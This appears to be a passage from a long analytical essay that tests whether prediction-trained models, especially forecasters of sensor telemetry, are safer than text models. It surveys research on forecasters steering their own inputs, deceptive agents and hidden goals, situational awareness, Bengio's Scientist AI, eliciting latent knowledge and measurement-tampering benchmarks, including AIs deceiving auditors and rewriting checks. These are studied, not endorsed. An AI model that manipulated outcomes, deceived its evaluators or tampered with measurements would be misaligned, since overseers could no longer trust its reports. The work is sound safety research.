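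For yes-or-no events, a suitable scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as desired, provided that the forecast's influence is limited. No such rule exists for more than two outcomes, which is a serious limitation for sensor models like Chronos, which predicts over 4,094 bins.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, considered a decision-maker who asks an expert what would happen after each possible action. An expert rewarded for accuracy has a reason to push the decision-maker towards the action with the most predictable result. Hudson proposes scoring several experts against one another, so that one expert's gain is another's loss. No expert then gains by making the outcome easier for everyone to predict. In a toy environment, training with this scoring improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

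These results describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence when maximising its score. Step-by-step training on fixed records does not reward doing so. But the results show that an accuracy score offers no protection if another part of the training process starts to reward influence.

### How choosing between models can reward steering

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested how a predictor could come to steer its own future inputs. In the simplest experiment, a learner predicted two random numbers, and the best prediction for both was zero. But predicting more than 0.5 for one made the other stop varying at the next step. The learner could therefore make a worse prediction now to get an easier task later.

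Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, almost never exploiting this opportunity. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. With large populations, the learners often sacrificed current accuracy for easier predictions later. The loss was unchanged, but selection between learners favored those whose earlier forecasts had made their own tasks easier.

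Another experiment produced the problem without any selection. An agent played a repeated game in which cooperating lowered its immediate reward but raised the next one. It learned through Q-learning, a standard form of reinforcement learning, set to count only the immediate reward. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated 80–90% of the time, because its past and present actions were correlated and the algorithm partly credited the present action for the effects of past ones. This experiment involved rewards, so it is weaker evidence about predictors. But it shows that setting an algorithm to count only immediate reward may not stop it from learning actions that raise later rewards.

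Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender that learned to predict what users would click, while its choices changed users' interests and who kept using the service. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also made the users change faster. The extra change appeared only once accuracy exceeded 60%, so a test on a weak model could miss the problem.

The researchers rotated learners between copies of the environment so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This greatly reduced steering in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender. Developers should probably check how they choose between models as well as how they train each one. If a company runs several forecasters live and keeps whichever has the smallest errors, it may be selecting the one that makes its surroundings most predictable.

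### Live telemetry compared with a fixed text corpus

A model that forecasts live telemetry is more exposed to these effects than one trained once on a fixed text corpus. If operators act on its forecasts, their actions affect the next readings, and the developer may retrain on those readings within days. If the developer also trains on total error over the live stream, or selects models by their live results, the process can favor models whose forecasts make later readings easier to predict.

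Not all sensor data carries this risk. If astronomers retrained a model of star brightness every night, its forecasts would not change the stars, although they might affect which stars the astronomers chose to observe. Nguyen and Fablet's ship data from 2019 is fixed, so a model's forecasts cannot change it. But if a port used a similar model to warn crews about congestion, the crews might change course, and the new ship tracks would partly reflect the warnings.

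A language model's output can also affect later training data, because people publish what it writes and developers may collect that text for the next model. But this feedback is usually slower than with live telemetry, and the model's output is mixed with writing from many other sources. If a text service retrained every day on how its users responded, its training data would be more like live telemetry than like Olmo 3's fixed corpus.

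Decisions can distort data even when nobody intends it. Krueger and colleagues cite medical records in which patients with asthma appeared to have a lower risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If doctors used this prediction to give such patients less care, their risk would rise, so a prediction can be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling.

Evidence about deployed forecasting is more limited. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) names traffic prediction as a case where new models learn from data that earlier models influenced, but its main result is theoretical. It proves that a broad class of algorithms that learn continuously from incoming data will converge to performative stability. Updating a model a little at a time therefore does not prevent it from settling on a self-fulfilling forecast.

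A model's error rate on live data can fall because the model has become better at forecasting or because its surroundings have become easier to forecast. An operator could distinguish these causes by withholding forecasts at randomly chosen times or places and comparing the outcomes with those where people see the forecasts. If the outcomes differ, the forecasts are influencing the data. The operator could then score different models on the withheld cases, where a forecast cannot improve its score by changing what people do.

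## Checking the claim that a predictor has no goals of its own

A model that never learned to steer its inputs could still have a goal, such as keeping its developers from changing it. The second claim is that a predictor has no preference about how the world turns out, which would rule out such a goal. Language models often write the words of characters who want things, so optimists have to explain how a model can do that without wanting anything itself.

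### Simulating an agent without sharing its goals

The best-known explanation comes from *Simulators* (2022), in which janus, a pseudonymous writer on language models, compares a predictor to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a person carrying out a plan, a rival trying to stop it and a falling rock, and they favour none of them. janus calls the trained model a simulator and the things it depicts simulacra. The model will write a villain's lines as readily as a hero's, and it will end the scene if such stories usually end there.

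janus's "prediction orthogonality thesis" holds that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goal, and with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power. The thesis combines two assumptions: agents of any intelligence can have any goal, and a good enough model can predict agents.

janus gives several reasons why prediction training should not build one overall goal into the model. Different documents contain people with incompatible goals. Many items, such as the year in a timestamp, are not anyone's attempt to achieve anything. When the next word is uncertain, the loss rewards the model for spreading its probability, whereas an agent maximising a score has no reason to become more random. janus also considers the idea that the model is an agent that cares only about playing roles. Such an agent should want easier text, try to improve itself and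 resist shutdown, but training never turns the model's outputs into actions and scores their consequences.

The thesis is only that a predictor *can* simulate agents without sharing their goals. It doesn't establish that a particular trained network has no goals, and janus limits the simulator account to networks that have actually learned to predict.

The word "simulator" has also caused confusion. Bereska and Gavves (2023) hypothesise in *Taming Simulators* that a sufficiently optimised text predictor will simulate the processes that produced the text. A commenter on janus's post distinguished this from a weaker reading, in which repeatedly sampling from the model simulates a scene step by step, however the network computes its probabilities. The weaker reading is easier to defend, but it doesn't describe what happens inside the network, where any goals would be.

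janus's definition of a simulator covers any type of data, including pixels and game states. The argument that training never scores the consequences of outputs is therefore an objective premise. The part about simulating agents has nothing to apply to in star data.

A test also needs a definition of a goal. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. By this definition, a classifier trained with ordinary log loss has no goal, but one trained with double weight on one class has a preference. Suppose the true chance of a dip in a star's brightness is 0.25, which is also the best answer under ordinary log loss. If a developer doubles the loss on dips to avoid missing planets, the best answer becomes 0.5/(0.5 + 0.75) = 0.4. A preference in this sense can therefore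 come from the loss function without any human-written text, though overestimating the chance of a dip is very different from trying to cause one.

### Nine accounts of what training produces

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a trained language model might be. The table gives the main consideration on each side, taken partly from that paper and partly inferred from how prediction training works. A deceptive agent here is a model that predicts well during training only so it can pursue some other goal later.

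| Account | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Loose collection of heuristics | Simple rules already reduce the loss | Predicting people should take some real optimisation |
| Model of which token follows which | This is what the loss measures | Good prediction requires modelling the world behind the text |
| Simulator with a repertoire of humans | People wrote most of the text | Text also depends on events beyond its authors |
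| Agent pursuing a stand-in, such as good grammar | Plausible early in training | Real prediction scores better, so more training should remove it |
| Agent minimising its own loss | The goal is short to describe | Training never scores the effects of its outputs |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | It could score well on fixed records | Training gives no credit for sacrificing accuracy now |
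| Deceptive agent | It can work out what to predict as it goes | It needs a long-term goal and knowledge of its situation |
| General inductor, which weighs every possible source of its data | Perhaps the simplest way to model the source | Pressure for fast computation works against it |
| Predictive model with fixed physical "cameras" | The goal of predicting is simple | It must encode which data sources count |

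Hubinger and colleagues drop the first four because they are interested only in models that can do a wide range of tasks at or above human level. That reason doesn't apply to a model that is given four days of a star's brightness. This model has no people to predict, so it could still plausibly be a collection of heuristics, and such heuristics would leave little room for a goal.

### Why prediction may be an easy goal to learn

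Hubinger and colleagues describe two ways training could produce a deceptive agent. In the first, the model picks up a rough substitute for the intended goal, then learns enough about the intended goal to fake it before training corrects the substitute. In the second, training favours the simplest network that scores well, and a network with a simple goal of its own may be simpler than one with a complicated intended goal.

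Both routes require the intended goal to be complicated. "Satisfy human preferences" is complicated even for a model that represents the world well, because the model must still encode what those preferences are or where to find them. "Predict the next item" adds almost nothing to what such a model already represents, so an honest predictor need not be much more complex than a deceptive one.

The camera, meaning the process that turns the world into data, complicates the comparison between an honest predictor and a deceptive agent. The predictor has to settle what it is predicting in unfamiliar cases, such as when several data sources fit its input. The agent could work this out whenever it needed to, but it would still have to encode how to measure success at its own goal. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the comparison depends mostly on whether the camera or that measure is simpler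 to specify, and they suggest collecting data in as simple a way as possible.

This argument presumably works better for star brightness than for text, because taking readings from a single telescope at regular intervals is a much simpler way to collect data than scraping the internet. One critic of the argument for text asked why the exact way developers scraped their data should be simpler to describe than the exact way they rate answers in reinforcement learning. This objection is weaker for a single telescope.

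### The case that deception is under 1% likely

One entry in an essay contest on AI risk argues that AI powerful enough to transform society is less than 1% likely to become deceptive by default. It says deception requires four things: a goal about the outside world, a goal that extends beyond the current training episode, an understanding of what the training is for, and situational awareness. Situational awareness means that the model knows it is a model in training and how its behaviour affects its parameter updates.

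The essay argues that prediction training is unlikely to produce either long-term goals or situational awareness. A long-term goal and the knowledge that it is in training help a model deceive its trainers only if it has both. Gradient descent makes small changes that reduce the loss immediately, so it doesn't favor developing one before the other exists.

This argument is weaker for situational awareness, which can reduce the loss without any deception. Hubinger and colleagues point out that knowing how AI systems work helps a model predict machine-learning papers, the decisions of AI companies and text written by other models. A commenter added that this benefit should grow as developers clean their data more strictly. Long-term goals have no apparent comparable benefit, so the essay's case depends mainly on them.

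For post-training, the essay argues that a base model understands instructions and ethical limits before it develops strong goals, so further training only has to direct the model towards what it already understands. This premise depends on the human-written content of the training data rather than on the prediction objective. The essay says that its argument covers only fields with large amounts of pretraining data and may not apply to robotics, so its estimate can't be assumed to hold for a robot trained on video.

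A later forum discussion produced somewhat higher estimates. Hubinger or one of his co-authors first put the chance that prediction training and light post-training would produce a coherent deceptive agent at about 1%, then raised it to about 5% when challenged. The challenger also suggested about 5%, for the case where prediction training alone produced AI able to replace all human experts. These figures are personal judgements, not experimental results.

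Hubinger and colleagues also worry that later training could give a predictor goals by reusing what it learned about people. To predict someone who plans ahead, a model needs some mechanism for planning. Reinforcement learning for helpfulness might start with the model predicting a helpful person, then discard everything about that person except the planning. They consider it plausible but uncertain that the model instead remains a predictor and only learns to predict the kind of text that people rate highly.

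This danger depends partly on the data. A model trained to predict star brightness has no planners to predict, so reinforcement learning would have no planning machinery to reuse, though it could still build some from scratch. Ship tracks are an intermediate case, because predicting a route may require estimating where the crew wants to go.

### Does greater capability require goals?

One researcher used to tell newcomers to the field that language models are simulators and would probably stay safe after a little fine-tuning. The researcher later retracted this view, which had left out how capable the models would need to be. Work beyond human ability, such as original research, runs into new obstacles, and the researcher argued that a system can overcome them only by choosing actions for their expected results. By this argument, a model that can do such work must already be goal-directed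 in this way, however its developers trained it.

A commenter replied that a system may be able to pursue goals without having the same goal in every context. The researcher accepted the distinction but argued that such a system would be unstable, because switching goals wastes effort and gives it a reason to settle on one. That argument doesn't show that training will make the system settle. If each prompt starts a separate task, a model can complete the task without keeping its goal for the next one.

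The retraction is about capability, so training on different data would not resolve the problem. A model could forecast the next brightness reading very well without being able to do research, and the objection wouldn't apply to it. But a sensor model that could direct a research programme would be open to the same objection as a text model.

Yudkowsky makes the related point that predicting a text can require more ability than its author used to write it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors. The page's author could multiply 89 by 97 to get 8,633, but a model that reads from left to right sees 8,633 first and must factor it to predict what comes next.

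In a forum discussion of a similar example, one commenter replied that if reversing the calculation were hard enough, the model would learn something easier instead. That may limit what current models learn, but it doesn't make the human author's ability an upper limit. Sensor data has no such limit either, because a star does no reasoning to produce its brightness, but predicting that brightness may require working out that a planet is about to pass in front. Yudkowsky's point undermines the idea that a predictor can be no more capable than its source, but it doesn't settle whether a more capable predictor has goals.

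### Agents among a predictor's hypotheses

In 2016, Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different worry, about an idealised predictor that considers every program that could have generated its data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some short programs might describe worlds in which intelligent agents develop. Those agents could output the right data for a long time so that the predictor came to rely on their program, then output something false when it served their purposes. The predictor would pass on the false output without having any goal itself.

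Hubinger and colleagues see a similar danger in the general inductor from the table. If it assigned a high probability to its data coming from a simulation, it would predict whatever data the people running the simulation were likely to give it.

In their 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that a predictor would have hidden goals. First, adding hidden goals to a theory makes it longer, and each added bit halves its starting probability, so ten bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. Second, planning uses computation that the network needs for accurate predictions. They add that the threat of hidden goals needs more research.

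The first reply works against goals that someone would have to add to a theory. It is weaker against Christiano's case, where the agents develop from simple laws and the program need not describe them. The reply about computation is stronger, because simulating a world takes an extremely large amount of computation. The worry applies in principle to any data, including star brightness, but it is remote for a small network that reads 200 brightness values at a time, because such a network lacks the computing power.

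### Could a star model learn that it is in training?

Training text contains the facts a language model would need to understand its situation. It describes neural networks, training methods and AI companies, and sometimes includes the outputs of earlier models. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a model might use these facts only to predict people who understand its situation, without applying them to itself.

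From the Kepler light curves, a model could learn about the telescope's timing, its noise and the effects of the software that cleaned the data. But the light curves contain no descriptions of neural networks, of someone adjusting the model's parameters or of people using it later. The model therefore has no evident way to learn the facts it would need for deception, though this is an inference rather than the result of a published test. If the inference is right, a model trained on star data would lack knowledge that deceptive alignment requires and that text supplies.

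The training process itself might, however, give a model a clue that it is being trained. LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio leads, discusses a possible "training awareness" signal that does not depend on the data. Developers often use dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training but usually not afterwards, so a network might behave differently depending on whether dropout is on. This could happen in a star model too, but the model would not know what the difference meant, because it would still lack the concepts of training, release and oversight.

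### Scientist AI

Bengio and colleagues agree that a model trained only to match human text is not goal-directed. But they worry that it could imitate human drives, such as self-preservation, and become dangerous as it grows more capable. Their 2025 design, Scientist AI, is meant to be a predictor that learns about agents without imitating them.

One part of the system proposes theories to explain the data, and another uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. The system treats text as evidence about its writer. If someone writes on a web page that a drug is safe, the data records that this person made the claim on a particular date. Whether the drug is safe is a separate question, and the system might explain the claim by the writer's wish to sell the drug. A language model, by contrast, learns to predict how the writer's text continues.

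The 2025 design includes other safeguards against hidden goals. The system keeps no memory between questions, and its training objective does not depend on its effects in the world. Each consistent question should have one correct probability, so that the system cannot influence people by choosing between equally good answers. Users can also ask what would happen if nobody saw the answer.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this into a formal argument. It requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the objective and updates depend only on a fixed dataset and the system's starting assumptions. It also bars developers from choosing between predictors based on what happens after release. A guardrail based on the predictor withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated risk of harm too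 much.

The paper then proves that, under certain assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a predictor that remains dangerous behind the guardrail. The reasoning is that serious harm would require many coordinated errors. If it took 20 specific errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 10²⁰. But a single hidden goal could cause all 20 together, so the result depends on the assumption that dangerous predictors are rare among the networks training might produce. The paper argues for that assumption but does not prove it for a working system.

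The proposal's safety case depends on text where it separates claims from facts. This step addresses a problem that human writing creates, and it is unnecessary for a star model because light curves contain no claims. Bengio and colleagues specify what the step must achieve for text but do not supply a finished method. Consequence-invariant training is a premise about the training objective, and a star model trained on a fixed record can also meet it.

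Critics doubt that the design would stay free of goals or remain accurate. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that the design, if it succeeded, would lead to the same alignment failures as agents, and questions whether an AI can predict the world without modelling itself. Another critic objects that predictions for a world where nobody sees the answer will be less accurate in the real one, where people ask for predictions to act on them. This loss of accuracy is real whenever an answer changes what people do.

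Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that a user could turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do and carrying out the answers. Robert Wiblin's summary of an interview with Bengio lists using the system as an agent among the project's longer-term goals. The safety result in the 2026 paper covers goals that arise inside the predictor. According to the paper, the result does not prevent people from using the predictor as part of an agent.

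## Checking the claim that there is no reward to hack

A robot rewarded whenever a camera shows a clean floor can clean the floor or block the camera. Optimists point out that a model trained on prediction has no equivalent of blocking the camera, because its forecasts are scored against a record that already exists and that it can't alter. But the model can still score well for reasons its designers did not intend, and even a perfect forecast of a sensor's readings can mislead the people who use it.

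### What a fixed record rules out

When a model predicts a ship's next recorded position, its output cannot change the file that holds the correct answer. If someone had covered a sensor during data collection, the model would have to predict the covered sensor's readings, but the model could not have covered the sensor.

This part of the claim therefore depends on the prediction objective. It fails once a system is scored on its actions, because those actions can affect the information used to score it.

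V-JEPA 2 is an exception even without any actions. Its designers had to stop it from making all its targets identical, which shows that a model can exploit its score in self-supervised training when the targets come from the model rather than from recorded data.

### Leaked answers

A fixed record can also reveal the answer a model is supposed to predict. Suppose a developer wants a model to predict the last reading in each series of four temperatures from the first three, and divides every reading by the average of all four. The scaled readings then always add up to 4, so the model can find the last one by subtracting the other three from 4. Chronos avoids this by scaling with only the earlier readings.

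The readings 18, 20, 22 and 21 average 20.25. Dividing the first three by this average gives scaled readings of about 0.889, 0.988 and 1.086, which add up to 2.963. Subtracting this sum from 4 gives 1.037, which is the fourth scaled reading, 21 divided by 20.25. A network that learns this subtraction can predict the fourth scaled reading almost perfectly without learning anything about temperature.

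Test data prepared in the same way would not expose the problem. The method would fail only in real use, when the fourth reading does not exist yet, so nobody can calculate the average. A language model can get a similarly misleading score on a test passage that also appears in its training data, because it can recite the passage.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A shortcut is a cue that correlates with the right answer in the available data but that the designers did not want the model to use. Researchers often call relying on a shortcut the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was reading the questioner's facial expressions and could not answer when he could not see a face.

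Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, looked for shortcuts in models trained without task-specific labels. In one case, they used PubMedCLIP, a medical image model, to help recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They combined 2,597 older scans of patients without COVID-19 with 535 scans from a newer collection that included COVID-19 cases. A classifier built on the model's features reached 88.6% accuracy, averaged over the two classes.

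The classifier's accuracy differed greatly between the two sources, which the overall figure did not show. It was right about every older scan, but in the newer collection it wrongly flagged 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The researchers traced which parts of the images made the model treat two COVID-19 scans as similar, and found that it relied on text-like markings. Those markings were little help in separating sick from healthy patients within the newer collection.

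Their industrial case was a simple fault detector that compares a photograph of a product with photographs of defect-free products. The detector relied partly on fine-grained detail in the background. When the researchers switched to a better method of resizing the images, which improved image quality but smoothed away that detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The problem extended beyond one weak detector. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already reported that every detector it examined was sometimes right for the wrong reasons, though combining several detectors reduced the effect. A 2024 paper states its finding in its title, *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*.

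None of these systems forecasts the next reading in a series, so their error rates can't be applied to models such as Chronos. The fault detector does not learn by prediction at all. The cases do show that a system can still learn shortcuts when it is trained without human labels.

Kauffmann and colleagues attribute many shortcuts more to the learning method than to the data. In their tests comparing pictures of garbage trucks, the image model CLIP relied on a logo in the corner, while two other models relied on the truck. CLIP learns by matching images with text, which makes written words especially useful to it. Adding the logo to every truck picture reduced CLIP's accuracy from 85.0% to 80.5%. But CLIP also learned from different data than the other two models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of its objective.

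A model that forecasts an instrument's readings is supposed to predict the instrument's quirks too. If a telescope's readings jump whenever it turns, a model that predicts the jump will forecast the readings better. This becomes a problem when someone uses the model to learn about the stars. Zuo and colleagues' 95% accuracy at sorting stars would be more convincing evidence about the stars if it held up on readings from a different telescope.

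A model that uses a shortcut gets a high score in a way nobody intended, but calling this "reward hacking" may seem too strong because the model has not interfered with anything. The danger of a shortcut is that it leads to wrong answers when conditions change, whereas an agent that blocks a camera changes the world to get its score.

### The guarded vault

Shortcuts and leaks make a model less reliable than one would expect from its score. A different problem remains even when every forecast is accurate. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the full version of the diamond example, in which a building called the SmartVault protects the diamond with sensors and machinery.

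A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions by the machinery, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and a search procedure looks for action sequences whose predicted videos they would approve of. Some of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so they have to judge by the video.

One sequence of actions might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a fake. If both videos look the same, the search has no basis for choosing the first sequence over the second. The predictor has correctly predicted the video, which was its task, and has not tampered with the camera. The tampering comes from choosing actions by their predicted video.

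To predict a faked video correctly, however, the model may need to work out that someone will tamper with the camera. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, meaning information that the model uses internally but does not show in its output. Eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK, is the problem of training the model to report this information honestly.

### Repairing a leak or covering the gauge

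The same problem can arise with a single gauge on a leaking pipe. Suppose a repair stops the leak 90% of the time, and after a repair the gauge reads normal only if the leak has stopped. Covering the gauge does nothing about the leak but produces a normal reading 99% of the time. A perfect predictor of the gauge would give these probabilities:

| Action | Gauge reads normal | Leak has stopped |
|---|---|---|
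| Repair the leak | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Cover the gauge | 0.99 | 0 |

Anyone who chooses the action with the best predicted reading will cover the gauge. More training data would not help, because the predictions are already correct. The person needs the information in the last column, but the predictor's training data contains only readings.

A second sensor helps if covering the gauge does not affect it. Suppose the second sensor always reads normal when the leak has stopped, but only 5% of the time while the pipe is leaking. Both sensors then read normal with probability 0.90 after a repair, but only about 0.05 after someone covers the gauge, so repair is now the better choice. But if someone can cover both sensors, each with a 99% chance of a normal reading, the probability that both read normal is about 0.98, and covering is again the better choice.

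Christiano and colleagues recommend many independent sensors but do not want safety to depend on them. A capable enough system might get around every sensor, and they consider it dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

### Conditioning on a reading or on a fact

People can use a predictor without having it compare actions, by giving it part of a record and having it predict what the rest probably contains. This is called conditioning. *Conditioning Predictive Models* distinguishes conditioning on an observation, such as "the camera shows a diamond", from conditioning on a fact, such as "the diamond is in the vault". A predictor directly supports only conditioning on observations, because its data consists of observations.

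Suppose the records cover 1,000 leaks, and crews repaired 900 and covered the gauge for the other 100. About 810 of the repairs and 99 of the covered gauges would produce normal readings. If an operator conditions on a normal reading, the leak has stopped in 810 of 909 cases, or 89%. Conditioning on the leak having stopped would leave only the successful repairs, but the gauge records don't show whether a leak has stopped.

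The example also shows that the result depends on how people use the prediction. Conditioning on a normal reading keeps the usual mix of crew actions, so most of the resulting cases are repairs. If people instead pick the action most likely to give a normal reading, they choose covering every time, and the leak never stops. Hubinger and colleagues accept that planning directly with such a predictor would probably require access to its latent knowledge. They argue that other uses may be safe without that access, although the operator still has to consider what else could have produced the chosen observation.

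### Training a model to report what it knows

An obvious solution is to give the predictor a second output, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, and train it to answer questions such as "Has the leak stopped?" But people can provide reliable answers only for cases they can check, such as a pipe they have dug up. They would have to hope that the reporter also answers honestly when they can't check.

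Two different reporters would pass this training. The "direct translator" translates the predictor's information about the pipe into human terms. The "human simulator" predicts what a person would conclude from the available evidence. On easy cases, they give the same answers. But when someone has covered the gauge in a way that an inspector would not notice, the direct translator answers that the pipe is still leaking, while the human simulator answers that it is fixed.

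If the people supplying the answers sometimes make mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces those mistakes. If they make none, both fit the training data equally well, and it is unclear which one gradient descent would find.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it gives what the system considers most likely. In one of their examples, a weather system receives reports from a station whose wind gauge is stuck at zero. If the system is scored on the actual wind, as measured by another station, it should disregard the gauge once it learns of the fault, but if it is trained to predict the first station's reports, it should keep predicting "no wind" because the next report will contain that.

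One theorem concerns evaluators whose mistakes follow a pattern that a system can learn. If such mistakes occur in training, every system that performs optimally under all conditions will give the answers the evaluator would accept rather than honest ones. Another theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. Training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator if the training method does not favour one fully capable system over another.

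The second theorem shows that feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee honesty, not that dishonesty is likely. A method that examined the network's internal activity, or that somehow favoured direct translation, would fall outside its assumptions. The theorems also describe ideal systems that respond optimally to every change in their surroundings, which no existing network does.

Friedl and colleagues also prove that, in suitable environments, a sufficiently capable system with enough information gives honest answers exactly when it gives true ones. Rewarding truth can therefore encourage honesty where people can check the answers. They add that their results apply to systems that are not agents, including Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, so designers who remove goals from a predictor still have to find a way to get honest answers from it.

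### Testing whether tampering can be detected

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) reported the first experiments on detecting tampering in this way. It introduced four text datasets. Each example described a situation and included several yes-or-no measurements of whether some desired outcome occurred. The measurements were always correct in the "trusted" examples, but in some "untrusted" examples they were all positive even though the outcome had not occurred. The task was to identify these fake successes without being given the true outcome for any untrusted example.

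One collection turned the guarded vault into short computer programs. Each program starts with a list containing a diamond, which a "protector" and a "robber" then change. Three measurements check the list for an object as shiny as a diamond, an object as hard as a diamond, and the word "Diamond" in the printed contents. In one fake success, the protector adds an equally hard rock and rewrites the code behind the other two checks before the robber removes the diamond, so all three checks still pass. The training set had 5,000 trusted examples and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% were fake successes.

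The other collections used stories about an AI that may deceive its auditors about its profits, rewritten passages, and programs that may pass their tests despite being wrong. The researchers trained language models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters to predict the measurements, then tried to turn the models into tampering detectors.

Their most successful technique used failed tampering, which leaves measurements in conflict. For example, if someone hacks only one of two cameras, the recordings disagree. The researchers trained a small classifier on the predictor's internal activity to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones with conflicting measurements. They hoped it would also recognise tampering that had fooled every measurement.

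This technique beat the simple alternatives on three of the four collections. On the programs that might be wrong, no technique beat the simplest methods. The paper is inconsistent about how close the best techniques came on the vault programs to matching a classifier trained on the true answers. The researchers are more cautious in their forum summary, *benchmarks for measurement tampering detection*, concluding that no technique came close to matching such a classifier reliably.

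The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples or prompted another model to write it, and no system was acting to avoid detection. Their predictors were language models, which had learned about code or human affairs before they received any measurements. The results are therefore only indirect evidence about a predictor trained on gauge readings alone.

A later method, from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025), instead trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled examples but disagree on some new, unlabelled ones. For the pipe, one classifier might learn "the leak has stopped" and another "the gauge reads normal". These would disagree if someone covered the gauge. Checking a few cases could then show which classifier to use. The paper reports competitive results on the tampering benchmark without using measurements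 from the untrusted examples. But the method assumes a minimum rate of disagreement between the two ideas in the new data, and someone still has to find cases where the truth can be checked.

These methods also need suitable measurements. In the forum summary, the researchers give the example of an AI that runs a power plant and could hack the electricity meters, or buy and resell electricity instead of generating it. More meters and short-term checks could expose both. One reviewer of the benchmark doubted that people could build such reliable, overlapping measurements for most of the important tasks they want AI to do.

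### What people write and what is so

Text has a similar gap, between claims and facts, which Scientist AI is designed to handle. If 80% of the pages that answer a question give the same wrong answer, a model that predicts those pages well will give that answer a probability of 0.8. In a hypothetical from the blog Astral Codex Ten, someone asks a language model for a superintelligent insight. The model calculates what the person is most likely to believe and answers that all problems are caused by the person's outgroup.

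Prompts have the same limitation as gauge readings. A user who wants a reliable news article might put a respected newspaper's name at the top of the prompt. Hubinger and colleagues point out that even a web address supplied with the training data is only another observation, which someone could have faked or mislabelled.

Human authors can make the gap worse by lying, advertising or repeating rumours. Errors in a star's brightness readings, by contrast, usually come from noise or faulty equipment. People can also deliberately distort machine telemetry, because an operator who will be blamed for a bad reading has a motive to cover the gauge.

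But text also contains evidence of its own errors. One page may describe a pipe as safe, while an inspection report describes a covered gauge and a later article explains who covered it. A language model can learn from these documents what tampering is and how people discover it, and a user can ask it about tampering in words. A model trained only on the gauge might learn that a covered gauge gives unusually steady readings. Before its developers could ask it whether the leak has stopped, they would have to build a reporter and find pipes they could dig up to check its answers.

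## Checking the claim that the model imitates people

With text, predicting and doing are almost the same, because a model that predicts the next word of a reply can also write the reply. Optimists therefore expect a model trained on human writing to do roughly what a person would do in the same situation. Outside text, predicting and doing can take different skills, so a model that is good at forecasting a gauge may be useless at repairing a pipe.

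### How a prediction becomes an act

Suppose the training data contains the question "Can you help me with this letter?" and the answer "Sure". Training raises the probability the model assigns to "Sure" after such a question. When someone later asks for help, software uses those probabilities to pick a word and displays it. If the word is "Sure", the user receives an offer of help. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, calls this the "magical transmutation of observations into behavior".

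Byrnes considers the way a base model turns predictions into output quite unlike anything brains do. A person listening to a speech predicts the coming sounds, but those predictions don't contain the muscle commands needed to give the speech. Byrnes argues that people copy each other because they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding after seeing a person they admire do it, or avoid it after seeing a person they despise do it. A base model can copy either person's writing without wanting anything.

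A model that forecasts a star's brightness outputs a number such as 1.002, not an action to carry out, and the star has no conduct for the model to copy. V-JEPA 2 receives an action as input and predicts the video that will follow, so its predictions are not movements either.

The premise that the model imitates people therefore depends on both people's writing and an objective that trains the model to continue it. It also depends on how people use the output. A base model might continue "I'm cold" with a sentence about putting on a coat. Byrnes points out that this is only text that resembles a goal, but once a developer connects the model to tools, the same kind of continuation can set off a real action.

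### Where an AI's abilities come from

Byrnes builds on *Where do you get your capabilities from?* (2023), in which the pseudonymous writer tailcalled argues that a capable AI must have got its solutions to common problems from somewhere. A programmer can write them in. A search, such as evolution or reinforcement learning, can try options and keep what works, which tailcalled calls consequentialism. Or the AI can copy people, who have already found many solutions.

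tailcalled lists prediction of the world separately from imitation. A model trained on recordings of the world instead of human text mostly has no capable agents to mimic. It learns a map of how things tend to go, which a developer can adapt to a narrower task, such as classifying images, or give to a system that chooses actions by their results. The same objective thus produces conduct from one kind of data and a map from another.

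This difference matters because of the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can serve any goal. tailcalled argues that the thesis does not hold for imitation, because the model copies actions that people chose in order to promote human values. A map does not have this advantage, since a good forecast of ship movements, for example, is as useful to a smuggler as to a coastguard.

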